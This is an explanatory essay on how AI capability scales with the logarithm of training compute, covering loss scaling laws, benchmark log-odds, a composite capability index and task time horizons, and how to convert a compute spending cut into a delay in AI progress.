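# Logarithmic returns to training compute: what each step in AI capability costs, and how a spending cut becomes a delay

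## What logarithmic returns mean

AI developers improve their models largely by using more computation to train them, and capability rises roughly with the logarithm of that computation. In practice, each equal step up in capability costs several times more than the step before it, which is a severe case of diminishing returns. If we know how fast spending grows and how much capability each multiplication of spending buys, we can estimate how long a given spending cut would delay AI progress.

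To train a language model, a developer runs text through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Each adjustment takes a huge number of multiplications and additions. Training compute is the total number of these operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single multiplication or addition of two numbers. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 4×10^21 FLOP, GPT-3 at 3×10^23 and GPT-4 at 2×10^25. Figures this far apart are easier to compare in tenfold steps, or orders of magnitude. GPT-4 took 5,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, which is 3.7 tenfold steps.

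Researchers commonly measure results by loss or by benchmark scores. Loss is a model's average error at predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score every model the same way, usually as a percentage correct.

Besides training models with more compute, researchers find better methods and data, which reduce the compute that a given capability requires. The yearly fall in that requirement is called algorithmic progress. Analysts combine both kinds of improvement in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a base year. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did, a run of 10^25 FLOP today equals 3×10^25 FLOP of effective compute, with last year as the base.

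### The formula

The basic relation is

K = a + b·log10(C)

where K is capability on some chosen measure and C is training compute. The logarithm, log10(C), is the power of ten that gives C: 2 for 100, 3 for 1,000, 25 for 10^25. The slope b is the amount K rises for each tenfold step, with methods held fixed. The constant a sets the starting level and depends on the units of C.

Comparing two models makes a drop out:

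K2 − K1 = b·log10(C2/C1)

The gain depends only on the ratio of the two amounts of compute. Going from 1 unit to 10 produces the same gain as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second step takes a thousand times as much additional compute. A gain of ΔK therefore requires multiplying compute by 10^(ΔK/b), whatever the starting amount.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in early 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave an example in which a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He chose the numbers for illustration. The example uses training cost as a measure of compute, which works as long as the price per FLOP stays the same. The table shows what the numbers imply and adds a $1 billion row calculated from the formula.

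| Training cost | Tasks solved | Extra money for the last 20 points | Points per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20% | – | – |
| $10 million | 40% | $9 million | 2.2 |
| $100 million | 60% | $90 million | 0.22 |
| $1 billion | 80% | $900 million | 0.022 |

The slope is 20 percentage points per tenfold step. A doubling of compute is about 0.3 of a tenfold step, so it buys 6 points; a tripling buys between 9 and 10. The last column shows the diminishing returns directly, since each extra million dollars achieves a tenth of what it achieved one row earlier. (In calculus terms, dK/dC = b/(2.3·C), so the gain from one more unit of compute is inversely proportional to the compute already in use.)

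The example also shows the formula's limits. With C in dollars, a is −100, so a $100,000 model would score zero and a cheaper one would score below zero. A $10 billion model would score 100%, and a $100 billion model 120%. Benchmark scores don't fall below zero or exceed 100%, so the formula describes only part of the curve, and one has to check that the range of interest falls within that part.

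The same arithmetic applies when companies set budgets. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Amodei and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed whether an AI company should put 70% of its compute into training rather than 50%. In Amodei's stylised numbers, the increase cost $20 billion and multiplied the training effort by 1.4. That is only 0.15 of a tenfold step, or about 3 points at the slope in the table. He thought the company might do better to spend the $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers.

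### Reading a chart with a logarithmic axis

Most published evidence for logarithmic returns comes as a chart that is easy to misread. The vertical axis shows capability on a linear scale, but the horizontal axis shows compute on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. The gap between 1 and 10 is therefore as wide as the gap between 10 and 100. On such a chart, K = a + b·log10(C) is a straight line with slope b.

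Progress in the coding example isn't proportional to spending, although the straight line on the logarithmic axis can make it look that way. On an ordinary axis, the line becomes a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. Suppose that axis is one metre long and runs from zero to $1 billion. The $1 million model sits one millimetre from the left edge, the $10 million model at one centimetre and the $100 million model at ten centimetres. The curve climbs from 20% to 60% within those first ten centimetres, then takes the remaining ninety to reach 80%.

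Readers may also misread these charts because they are used to a different kind. Charts of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, usually put the logarithmic scale on the vertical axis, where a straight line makes exponential growth look less dramatic than it is. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), a second essay by Ord, points out that putting the logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis does the opposite and makes the trend look better than it is. The standard names for the two types, log-linear and linear-log, are easy to confuse, and Ord proposes "log-x chart" for the second.

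His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model in September 2024. One plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, against training compute. The points rise in a nearly straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic and has no numbers. Readers can see that returns are roughly logarithmic, but they can't work out the slope, which they would need to estimate the cost of further progress.

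Benchmark scores also can't keep following a straight line, because they stop at 100%. Over a wide enough range of compute, they form an S-curve that is flat at the bottom, nearly straight in the middle and flat again near the top. Ord still thinks "logarithmic" is a fair summary, since most of the gain happens in the middle. That seems right for a single benchmark in mid-range, but scores may flatten near the top because the test has too few hard questions, even if the models are still improving.

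### Two readings of the same rule

Probably the best-known statement of the rule comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025). In a blog post of 9 February called *Three Observations*, he wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly "the log of the resources" that go into training and running it. By resources he meant chiefly training compute, data and inference compute (the compute a finished model uses to answer a question). He added that the gains appear to be continuous and predictable however much one spends, and that the scaling laws that predict them have held over many orders of magnitude.

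This is less precise than K = a + b·log10(C). Altman gives no unit for intelligence and no slope, and he puts three resources under a single logarithm without giving their relative weights. His post is good evidence of what a leading developer believes about its own returns, but it can't be used to estimate b. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview with Patel that if intelligence is the log of compute, "whoever can do lots of compute is a big winner."

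Ord published *The Scaling Paradox* on 13 January 2025, a few weeks before Altman's post. He describes much the same relation but is far less impressed by it. GPT-3 used roughly 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 roughly 70 times that of GPT-3, and each jump brought an obvious improvement. But Ord remarks that in any other area of life, people would certainly hope to notice an improvement after putting in 70 times the resources, and would take a continuing need for such increases as a sign that the approach was scaling badly. Computer scientists usually regard a problem as intractable, or at least intractable by the method in use, when resources must grow exponentially to yield linear gains. Such growth is typical of brute force, where a program tries every possibility in turn.

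Better algorithms don't rescue the picture, on his account. He cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that algorithmic progress divides the compute needed by about 3 each year. In the formula, an efficiency gain of m turns C into m·C:

K = a + b·log10(m·C) = (a + b·log10(m)) + b·log10(C)

The constant has risen but b hasn't changed, so on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis the whole line moves left and keeps the same slope. Amodei describes the same effect at an AI company, where a twofold "compute multiplier" lets a developer reach the 40% mark for $5 million instead of $10 million and the 60% mark for $50 million instead of $100 million. The next 20 points still cost ten times as much as the last. Anthropic and its competitors regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and occasionally one of about 10.

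Ord's example of a real change in the curve's shape comes from game-playing programs, which search through possible sequences of moves. A technique called alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip branches that can't affect its choice. The compute required still grows exponentially with the depth of the search, but the exponent halves, which would double the slope on a log-x chart. Ord sees no comparable change in how language models scale, but he offers no before-and-after measurements of the slope.

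If better methods reduce the constant by a factor of 3 every year, it falls by a factor of 243 in five years, which is equivalent to 2.4 tenfold steps of compute that nobody had to buy. Computer scientists consider reducing a constant a minor achievement because exponential growth soon outweighs it, but that reasoning applies to a reduction that happens once. Ord is right that each further step remains as expensive relative to the last as it was before. For questions about timing, though, a yearly factor of 3 from better methods has the same effect as a yearly factor of 3 from bigger data centres.

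Ord resolves the paradox by arguing that AI progress is impressive per year but poor per unit of resources. He sees the scaling laws as smooth and long-lasting evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", but he doesn't conclude that the companies are being foolish. Predictability was very valuable to the people who first acted on it. Even a training run thousands of times larger than any earlier experiment was within a big company's budget, so there was plenty of room to keep scaling despite the poor returns. Ord and Altman roughly agree on what each step costs, but how much it is worth is an open question. Ord supplies the main reply to his own argument, which is that the benefits of AI may grow much faster than the technical metrics, so returns could be poor in benchmark points and excellent in money. Altman asserts a strong version of this, calling the value of linearly increasing intelligence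 "super-exponential".

Whether the returns are poor also depends on the scale one picks for K. If capability on some measure is logarithmic in compute, then 10^(K/b) is also a legitimate measure of the same models, and it rises in direct proportion to compute. Loss follows a power law, not a logarithm. The formula applies to particular measures over particular ranges, which need to be specified.

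### Why progress looks steady anyway

If returns diminish this sharply, one might expect AI progress to have slowed to a crawl. It hasn't, because the inputs have grown exponentially, and a logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line. Suppose training compute multiplies by g each year and algorithmic progress contributes a further factor of h. After t years effective compute has grown by (g·h)^t, and capability has risen by

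b·t·log10(g·h)

which is the same amount every year. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimate of 4 for g alongside the 3 for h, so effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, slightly more than one tenfold step. Somewhat over 40% of the resulting gain comes from algorithms (log 3 divided by log 12). With the illustrative slope of 20 points, and a start at 20%, three years look like this:

| Year | Training compute | Compute added that year | Effective compute | K |
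|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 41.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 144 | 63.2 |
| 3 | 64 | 48 | 1,728 | 84.8 |

The last column shows steady progress of about 22 points a year, while the bill for new compute in the third column quadruples each time. "AI is improving steadily" and "AI has sharply diminishing returns" can both be true because they describe the same process.

Estimates of g vary, partly because people measure different things. In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that compute was growing threefold a year. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, told Patel that the company had tried to raise its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months, or by a factor of 3.2 to 4.6 a year. The yearly gain depends on the logarithm of g, so it varies less than g does. With h at 3, a g of 3 gives 19 points a year in the example and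 a g of 4.6 gives 23. An error in b matters more because the yearly gain is proportional to b. A slope of 10 points instead of 20 halves the rate of progress.

Capability rises steadily only while its inputs grow exponentially. Amodei expects AI to lift economic growth to perhaps 10–20% a year, and he told Patel that if compute came to make up most of what the economy produces, the economy's growth would limit compute's growth. Compute would then stop growing threefold. Capability would keep rising, but by a smaller amount each year, through slower growth in compute and whatever algorithmic progress remained.

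To estimate the effect of a spending cut, we first choose the capability measure K, because the slope b has no meaning without a scale. We then estimate b, ideally from models that differ in compute but share the same methods. Together, K and b give the compute needed for the next step in capability, which is 10^(ΔK/b) times the present compute. A cut lowers C, and we use the formula to calculate how much capability is lost as a result. Dividing that loss by the yearly rate of progress gives the delay in years. Finally, we check whether training compute still drives most of the improvement and whether new models still land near the line.

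## Choosing a measure of capability

The choice of capability measure, K, affects both the shape of the returns and the slope, because two models can be close on one measure and far apart on another. Researchers mostly use loss, the percentage score on a benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, or the length of the tasks a model can finish. The formula K = a + b·log10(C) fits some of these much better than others, and most of them only over a limited range.

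### Loss

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 2.3, the right token typically had a probability of about 10%, because e^(−2.3) ≈ 0.10. Cutting the loss by 0.1 raises that to about 11%.

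The best-known early measurements came from OpenAI, where Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When they divided each compute budget well between a bigger model and more training, the loss followed a power law:

L = (C0/C)^0.050

C0 is a constant that depends on the text and how the researchers split it into tokens. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of 10.9%. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. In the Forethought essay on the scaling paradox, Ord emphasizes how small the exponent is. If accuracy means 1/L, the compute required grows with the twentieth power of accuracy, and halving the loss takes 2^20 (about a million) times the compute.

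Kaplan's power law has no floor, so the predicted loss approaches zero as compute grows. Real text is partly unpredictable, since many words could follow "she opened the", and no model can get to zero. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it in their own range. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula with a floor:

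L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which no amount of compute can remove. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training it on a limited amount of text. Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

To get from this formula to compute, we need the cost of a training run. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6·N·D, and a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against data. The loss is lowest when a little more compute would do equal good in either place, which happens when α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. If the developer keeps to that balance as the budget grows, both penalties shrink at the same rate, and their sum is again a power law:

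L − E = k·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α + β)

Researchers call L − E the reducible loss, because it is the part that more compute can still remove.

Hoffmann and Kaplan disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and data. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing each about 3.2 times, and tested this with a model called Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher. Because C was the same for both models, this gain is a clear example of algorithmic progress.

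The numbers in the Chinchilla formula needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their refit gave E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the models instead of summing them. That also explained some confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. The original estimates implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team used to train Chinchilla itself. The correction also raises γ from 0.155 to 0.178.

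That still leaves a large gap between Kaplan's exponent and Chinchilla's. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced it to three choices in the earlier study, which used small models, left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, and fitted no floor to the loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. An exponent of 0.05 therefore describes how total loss fell in Kaplan's range, while the reducible loss falls much faster.

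### Where the logarithm comes from

A power law isn't a logarithm, but with a small exponent it looks like one. Measure compute relative to the starting amount, so that C = 1 at the start. We can write any power as an exponential, C^(−α) = e^(−α·ln C), and for small x, e^(−x) is close to 1 − x. So

C^(−α) ≈ 1 − α·ln C

The share of the starting loss that compute has removed is then about α·ln C, or 2.3·α·log10(C). This is the formula for K with slope b = 2.3·α. At α = 0.05, the slope is 11.5% of the starting loss per tenfold increase in compute.

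The approximation holds only while α·ln C is small. Under the exact power law, the first three tenfold increases in compute reduce loss by 10.9%, 9.7% and 8.6% of its starting value, each reduction about nine-tenths of the one before. After two increases, the total reduction is 20.6% under the power law and 23.0% under the straight line, which is close enough for most purposes. After six, the totals are 50% and 69%. Fitting the line through the middle of the data would reduce the error within the data's range, but the line would still predict too low a loss for compute beyond it.

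With the corrected Chinchilla exponent, the straight-line approximation becomes inaccurate almost immediately. The first three steps remove 34%, 22% and 15% of the starting reducible loss. Under the approximation, each step would remove 41%, which adds up to more than 100% after three steps. The table applies the corrected estimates to a developer who always balances model size and data.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the last tenfold step |
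|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.736 | 2.553 | – |
| 10^21 | 0.488 | 2.305 | 0.248 |
| 10^22 | 0.324 | 2.141 | 0.164 |
| 10^23 | 0.215 | 2.032 | 0.109 |
| 10^24 | 0.143 | 1.960 | 0.072 |

Over these four steps, the typical probability of the right token rises from 7.8% to 14.1%. A perfect predictor would reach 16.3%. Each step adds a third less than the one before, so on this scale returns diminish faster than logarithmically. Total loss includes an amount that nobody can remove, so a curve of total loss has to flatten however well the models do on the rest. This floor alone is enough to produce the bend that Ord noticed in Chinchilla's loss curve on a chart with two logarithmic axes, which he took as a sign of still worse scaling.

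The last rows deserve less trust than the first because Hoffmann's experiments at fixed compute budgets ended at 3×10^21 FLOP, and GPT-4 used nearly four tenfold steps more than that. Within the range of those experiments, the formula has held up reasonably well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper could be read as giving three different parameter counts for each model, up to 15.2% apart, and that the choice of count barely affected the fitted numbers or the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

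The form of the equation is still in doubt. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that it has little theoretical support, and a small neural network predicted their losses better than the formula did. They still found power laws almost everywhere they looked, even in models trained to predict random walks on a random network, where the data contain no power laws. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a replacement formula. On the full set of training runs in one collection, it roughly halved the error at sizes between those in the fit (from 0.77 to 0.41 on the paper's error measure) but hardly improved the furthest extrapolation (2.46 to 2.32). On a sparser, L-shaped selection of runs, it cut the error on the furthest extrapolation from 9.82 to 1.57. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local empirical models, which seems right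 here. The general shape is secure, but it doesn't support a secure forecast of loss several tenfold steps out.

For one transformation of loss the logarithmic formula is exact, at least if the power law is. Taking logarithms of L − E = k·C^(−γ) gives

−log10(L − E) = −log10(k) + γ·log10(C)

If K is minus the logarithm of the reducible loss, its slope is constant at γ, or 0.178 per tenfold step in compute. But calculating K requires knowing E, and the two published estimates of E (1.69 and 1.82) differ by 0.13, nearly as much as the whole reducible loss at 10^24 FLOP, which is 0.143.

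### Benchmark percentages

People care about loss mainly because models with lower loss tend to be more useful, and benchmarks measure usefulness more directly. But benchmark scores follow the S-curve described earlier, so we can use them to compare models only within a limited range. The flat part at the bottom of the curve can be above 0% because, as Epoch AI points out, guessing alone earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options.

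The usual equation for the curve is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + b·log10 C)))

where p is the share of questions that the model answers correctly. It looks awkward, but rearranging it gives a straight line:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·log10(C)

The left-hand side is the log-odds. A model that gets half the questions right has odds of 1 to 1, and the log-odds are zero. A score of 73% corresponds to log-odds of 1, 88% to 2, 95% to 3 and 99% to 4.6. Scores below 50% give negative values. Unlike a percentage, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line can continue indefinitely without producing an impossible score. (Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and no gentle curve describes those well.)

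The transformation also helps show when the raw percentages are good enough. The gain in p from a small increase in log10(C) is proportional to p·(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. Between 30% and 70%, the gain stays within 16% of that maximum, so fitting a straight line to the raw scores introduces little error. The gain is more than a third below the maximum at 80%, and 96% below it at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% takes as large an increase in log-odds as going from 23% to 77%, so progress measured in percentage points can seem to have nearly stopped while log-odds are still rising.

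The two scales are very similar in the middle of the range. The four scores in Amodei's coding example, from 20% to 80%, become log-odds of −1.39, −0.41, 0.41 and 1.39, which are also close to a straight line, with an average slope of 0.92 per tenfold step. Further out, the log-odds line gives 91% for a $10 billion model and 96% for a $100 billion one, instead of running past 100%, and about 9% instead of zero for a $100,000 model.

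Log-odds often need two adjustments, one for guessing and one for errors in the answer key. Let g be the score from pure guessing and c the highest achievable score, which may be below 100% because some of the official answers are wrong. The adjusted formula is ln((p − g)/(c − p)). On a test with four options and no errors, the midpoint is then 62.5% rather than 50%. The ceiling c matters more when scores are high. Suppose 5% of the answer key is wrong and a new model raises the best score from 90% to 94%. Plain log-odds rise by 0.55, but with c = 95% they rise by 1.65. Since a small mistake about the quality of a test can change the apparent progress threefold, there is good reason to leave nearly saturated benchmarks out of the estimate.

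Even in mid-range, a slope from one benchmark doesn't carry over to another, because the slope depends on the test as well as the models. The slope b is large when the questions are all about equally hard, since models then go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a narrow range of capability, and small when the questions run from trivial to nearly impossible. A single benchmark also rarely lasts long enough to cover several generations of models.

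### A composite index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with both problems by placing many benchmarks and many models on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Every model has a capability K, and every benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s·(K − d)))

In log-odds, this is s·(K − d). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and a large s means scores rise quickly once capability nears the difficulty.

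An example with invented scores shows how the method compares models that never took the same test. Both tests have a slope of 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 82%, or 1.5 in log-odds, so its capability is 1.5. Model B also scores 18% on the hard test, or −1.5 in log-odds, so that test's difficulty is 3. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 50%, so C's capability equals the test's difficulty of 3, twice as far above A as B is.

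Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores. A computer searched for the values of K, d and s that best reproduced all the scores together. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models add little information about how the benchmarks compare. The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every K and d, or if you double every K and d and halve every s. The team therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, OpenAI's o1 has 2.28 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index uses the same method with a different zero and unit, so slopes from one version can't be used with capabilities from the other.

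The index is calculated without training compute or release dates, which makes it attractive for estimating b. If its developers had assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of compute, finding that relation in the results would prove nothing. Although the fit used no dates, the capability of the best models rose roughly linearly over time, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

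The independence isn't complete, though, since Ho and colleagues chose an S-curve partly because benchmark scores tend to follow one as compute grows. If scores follow an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, and the index defines capability so that scores also follow an S-curve in capability, capability will be roughly linear in the logarithm of compute. The data could still have contradicted this, for instance if different benchmarks had implied different curves. But a straight line on the ECI is weaker evidence for a logarithmic law than it would be on a scale built another way.

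A single number also hides differences in what models do well. Claude models tended to do better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are also shaky, because most models score near zero on them, where the S-curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

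### Time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares models with people, which is easier for most people to interpret than an index value such as 2.65. Its researchers record how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mainly in software, and then check which of those tasks a model completes. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, or to 80% in the stricter version.

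Ho and colleagues connected this measure to their index. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models with both figures, and checked it on the rest. The relation was strong (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit):

H = e^(3.69·K − 4.58)

H is the 50% time horizon in minutes. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 corresponds to a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 to about 3 hours. Each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40.

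Substituting K = a + b·log10(C) puts the logarithm of compute inside an exponential, and the two undo each other:

H = constant × C^(1.6·b)

So the logarithm of the time horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and each tenfold step multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. With a made-up slope of 0.3 index units per tenfold step, the factor is 3. A developer would then pay ten times as much for tasks three times as long, which is still a diminishing return. Above a slope of 0.62, the horizon would grow faster than compute and returns would be increasing. (Other researchers have related time horizon to compute directly, without going through an index.)

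The contrast is even sharper over time. When the same models improve linearly, by 0.55 units a year, their horizon grows exponentially, multiplying by 7.6 each year and doubling about every four months.

The exponential growth in time horizons may have as much to do with how long tasks take people as with how AI improves. A fluent speaker of Hungarian can translate a page in half an hour, while someone who has to learn the language first needs years. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time people need by the same factor, a model that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing time horizon. This seems plausible, but it depends on what counts as an equal step, which has no agreed definition.

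### Does capability have a unit?

Sound has the same ambiguity. Ten identical loudspeakers produce ten times the acoustic power of one, but only 10 more decibels, and a hundred produce only 20 more. Adding loudspeakers therefore has diminishing returns in decibels but not in watts. The watt at least has a clear physical definition, whereas researchers have several scales for AI capability and no way to show that equal distances on any of them are equal amounts of capability.

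This is a serious objection to any claim about diminishing returns. The next table shows the gain from each tenfold step in three ways, using the training runs from the loss table above.

| Tenfold step (FLOP) | Fall in loss | Gain in −log10(reducible loss) | Gain in 1/(reducible loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 to 10^21 | 0.248 | 0.178 | 0.69 |
| 10^21 to 10^22 | 0.164 | 0.178 | 1.04 |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | 0.109 | 0.178 | 1.57 |
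| 10^23 to 10^24 | 0.072 | 0.178 | 2.36 |

Progress per step slows down, stays constant or speeds up, depending on the column. All three scales put the models in the same order, so a test that only ranks models can't show which scale is right.

The objection is weaker if we count the return per FLOP, because all three scales then show diminishing returns. Even 1/(reducible loss) grows only as C^0.178, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.5. We would have to raise it to a power of more than 5.6 to get increasing returns. The economic value of a model might conceivably rise that steeply, and Ord and Altman both allow that returns in money could look nothing like returns in benchmark points. So "sharply diminishing" fairly describes how loss and benchmark scores respond to compute, but the data can't settle whether it describes how much better AI gets in some absolute sense.

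Delays don't need the unit. Suppose that, as planned, a developer would reach some level of capability in August, and that after a cut it gets there the following March. The delay is seven months whether we give that level in index points, log-odds or hours of human work. More generally, let X(t) be effective compute at time t on the planned path and Y(t) effective compute after the cut. The delay T is the extra time that the developer needs to catch up:

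Y(t + T) = X(t)

K doesn't appear in this equation, and any increasing function of effective compute gives the same answer. In the logarithmic formula, b cancels because the capability lost to a cut and the yearly rate of progress are both proportional to it. Algorithmic progress isn't a problem either, because it is defined only by the compute needed to reach a fixed capability.

We still need a measure that puts models in the right order. A benchmark on which every recent model scores 97% can't separate them, so we can't use it to work out when a level of capability was reached. Giving a single figure for the delay also assumes that all skills slow down together, but a developer short of compute might protect its coding models and let image understanding fall further behind. Whatever scale we use, we still have to judge how much the extra capability is worth before we can decide whether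 the next step justifies spending $10 billion or whether a seven-month delay matters.

### Matching the measure to the question

Loss is useful for studying a single developer's training runs. It changes smoothly, small runs help predict larger ones, and a developer can use it to decide how to divide a budget between model size and data. It is a poor guide to progress across the industry, because loss figures aren't comparable between models that use different vocabularies or texts, and few people could say how much more capable a model becomes when its loss falls by 0.07.

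For a specific ability, such as answering 90% of the questions on a certain exam, a benchmark of that ability is the obvious choice. The calculation should use the log-odds of the score, and it works best if current models score between 20% and 80%.

A composite index is the default for estimating a delay to AI progress as a whole, because it covers several generations of models and draws on many tests. Its steps can also be described without an abstract unit. Ho and colleagues suggest counting in jumps from GPT-4 to GPT-5, a distance that people who have used both models have at least a rough sense of. On this scale o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a jump above GPT-4.

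Time horizon is better for questions about work, such as how long a job someone could hand to a model. Because time horizon grows by multiplication, the calculation should use doublings instead of hours. Going from 4 hours to 8 adds far more time than going from 4 minutes to 8, but each is one doubling. With K = log2(H), b is the number of doublings per tenfold step, and the rest of the arithmetic is unchanged.

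Running the calculation on two measures is worthwhile where the data allow. The two estimates of lost capability will be in units that can't be compared, but both delays will be in months. With perfect data the two delays would agree. If the index gives five months and the time horizon gives nine, the measures rank the models differently or imply different rates of algorithmic progress, and the uncertainty in the delay is at least as wide as the four-month gap.

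## Measuring what a tenfold increase in compute buys

The cleanest way to measure the slope b would be to train two models with the same methods, give one ten times as much compute, and compare their scores. AI companies run experiments like this to plan large training runs, but outsiders mostly see only the finished models. They can compare many models from different developers, compare models of different sizes within one family, or follow the best models over time and divide their improvement by the growth in compute. In each comparison, something other than compute also changes, and the estimate of b includes part of its effect.

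### Comparing many models at once

The simplest method is to plot models' scores against their training compute and draw a line through the points. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) does this for two benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, and MATH Level 5, the hardest problems from a collection of competition mathematics. Above 10^24 FLOP, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. Below that, most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format. MATH Level 5 scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter.

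Scores vary widely around the trend. In Epoch AI's table, Llama 3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B both used about 8×10^24 FLOP, but Llama scored 22% on MATH Level 5, while Qwen, released five months later, scored 58%. At Denain's slope, a gap that large would take more than two tenfold increases in compute. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 33%, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 43% a year later with a sixteenth of the compute.

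Scatter alone only makes the slope less certain. It biases the slope when models with more compute also differ in some other way. Large models tend to be newer than small ones, so the slope of a line fitted to all of them includes some of the gains from better methods, and b comes out too high. Recent small models have the opposite effect. Denain notes that DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 all beat older models that used the same compute.

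The trends also leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. Versions of o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have the five highest GPQA Diamond scores in the table, from 56% to 70%, but none has a compute estimate. The best score among models with an estimate is 51%, from Llama 3.1-405B.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these influences statistically. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. They then fitted the equation

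log-odds of score = constant + b·log10(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures what developers in general learned from one of the three release periods to the next. The developer effect captures how well a company's models do compared with other models that used the same compute. The researchers gave ten companies, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, their own effect and grouped the rest by size. The remainder is whatever is particular to one model. With the first two effects in the equation, b measures what compute adds after allowing for when a model came out and who made it.

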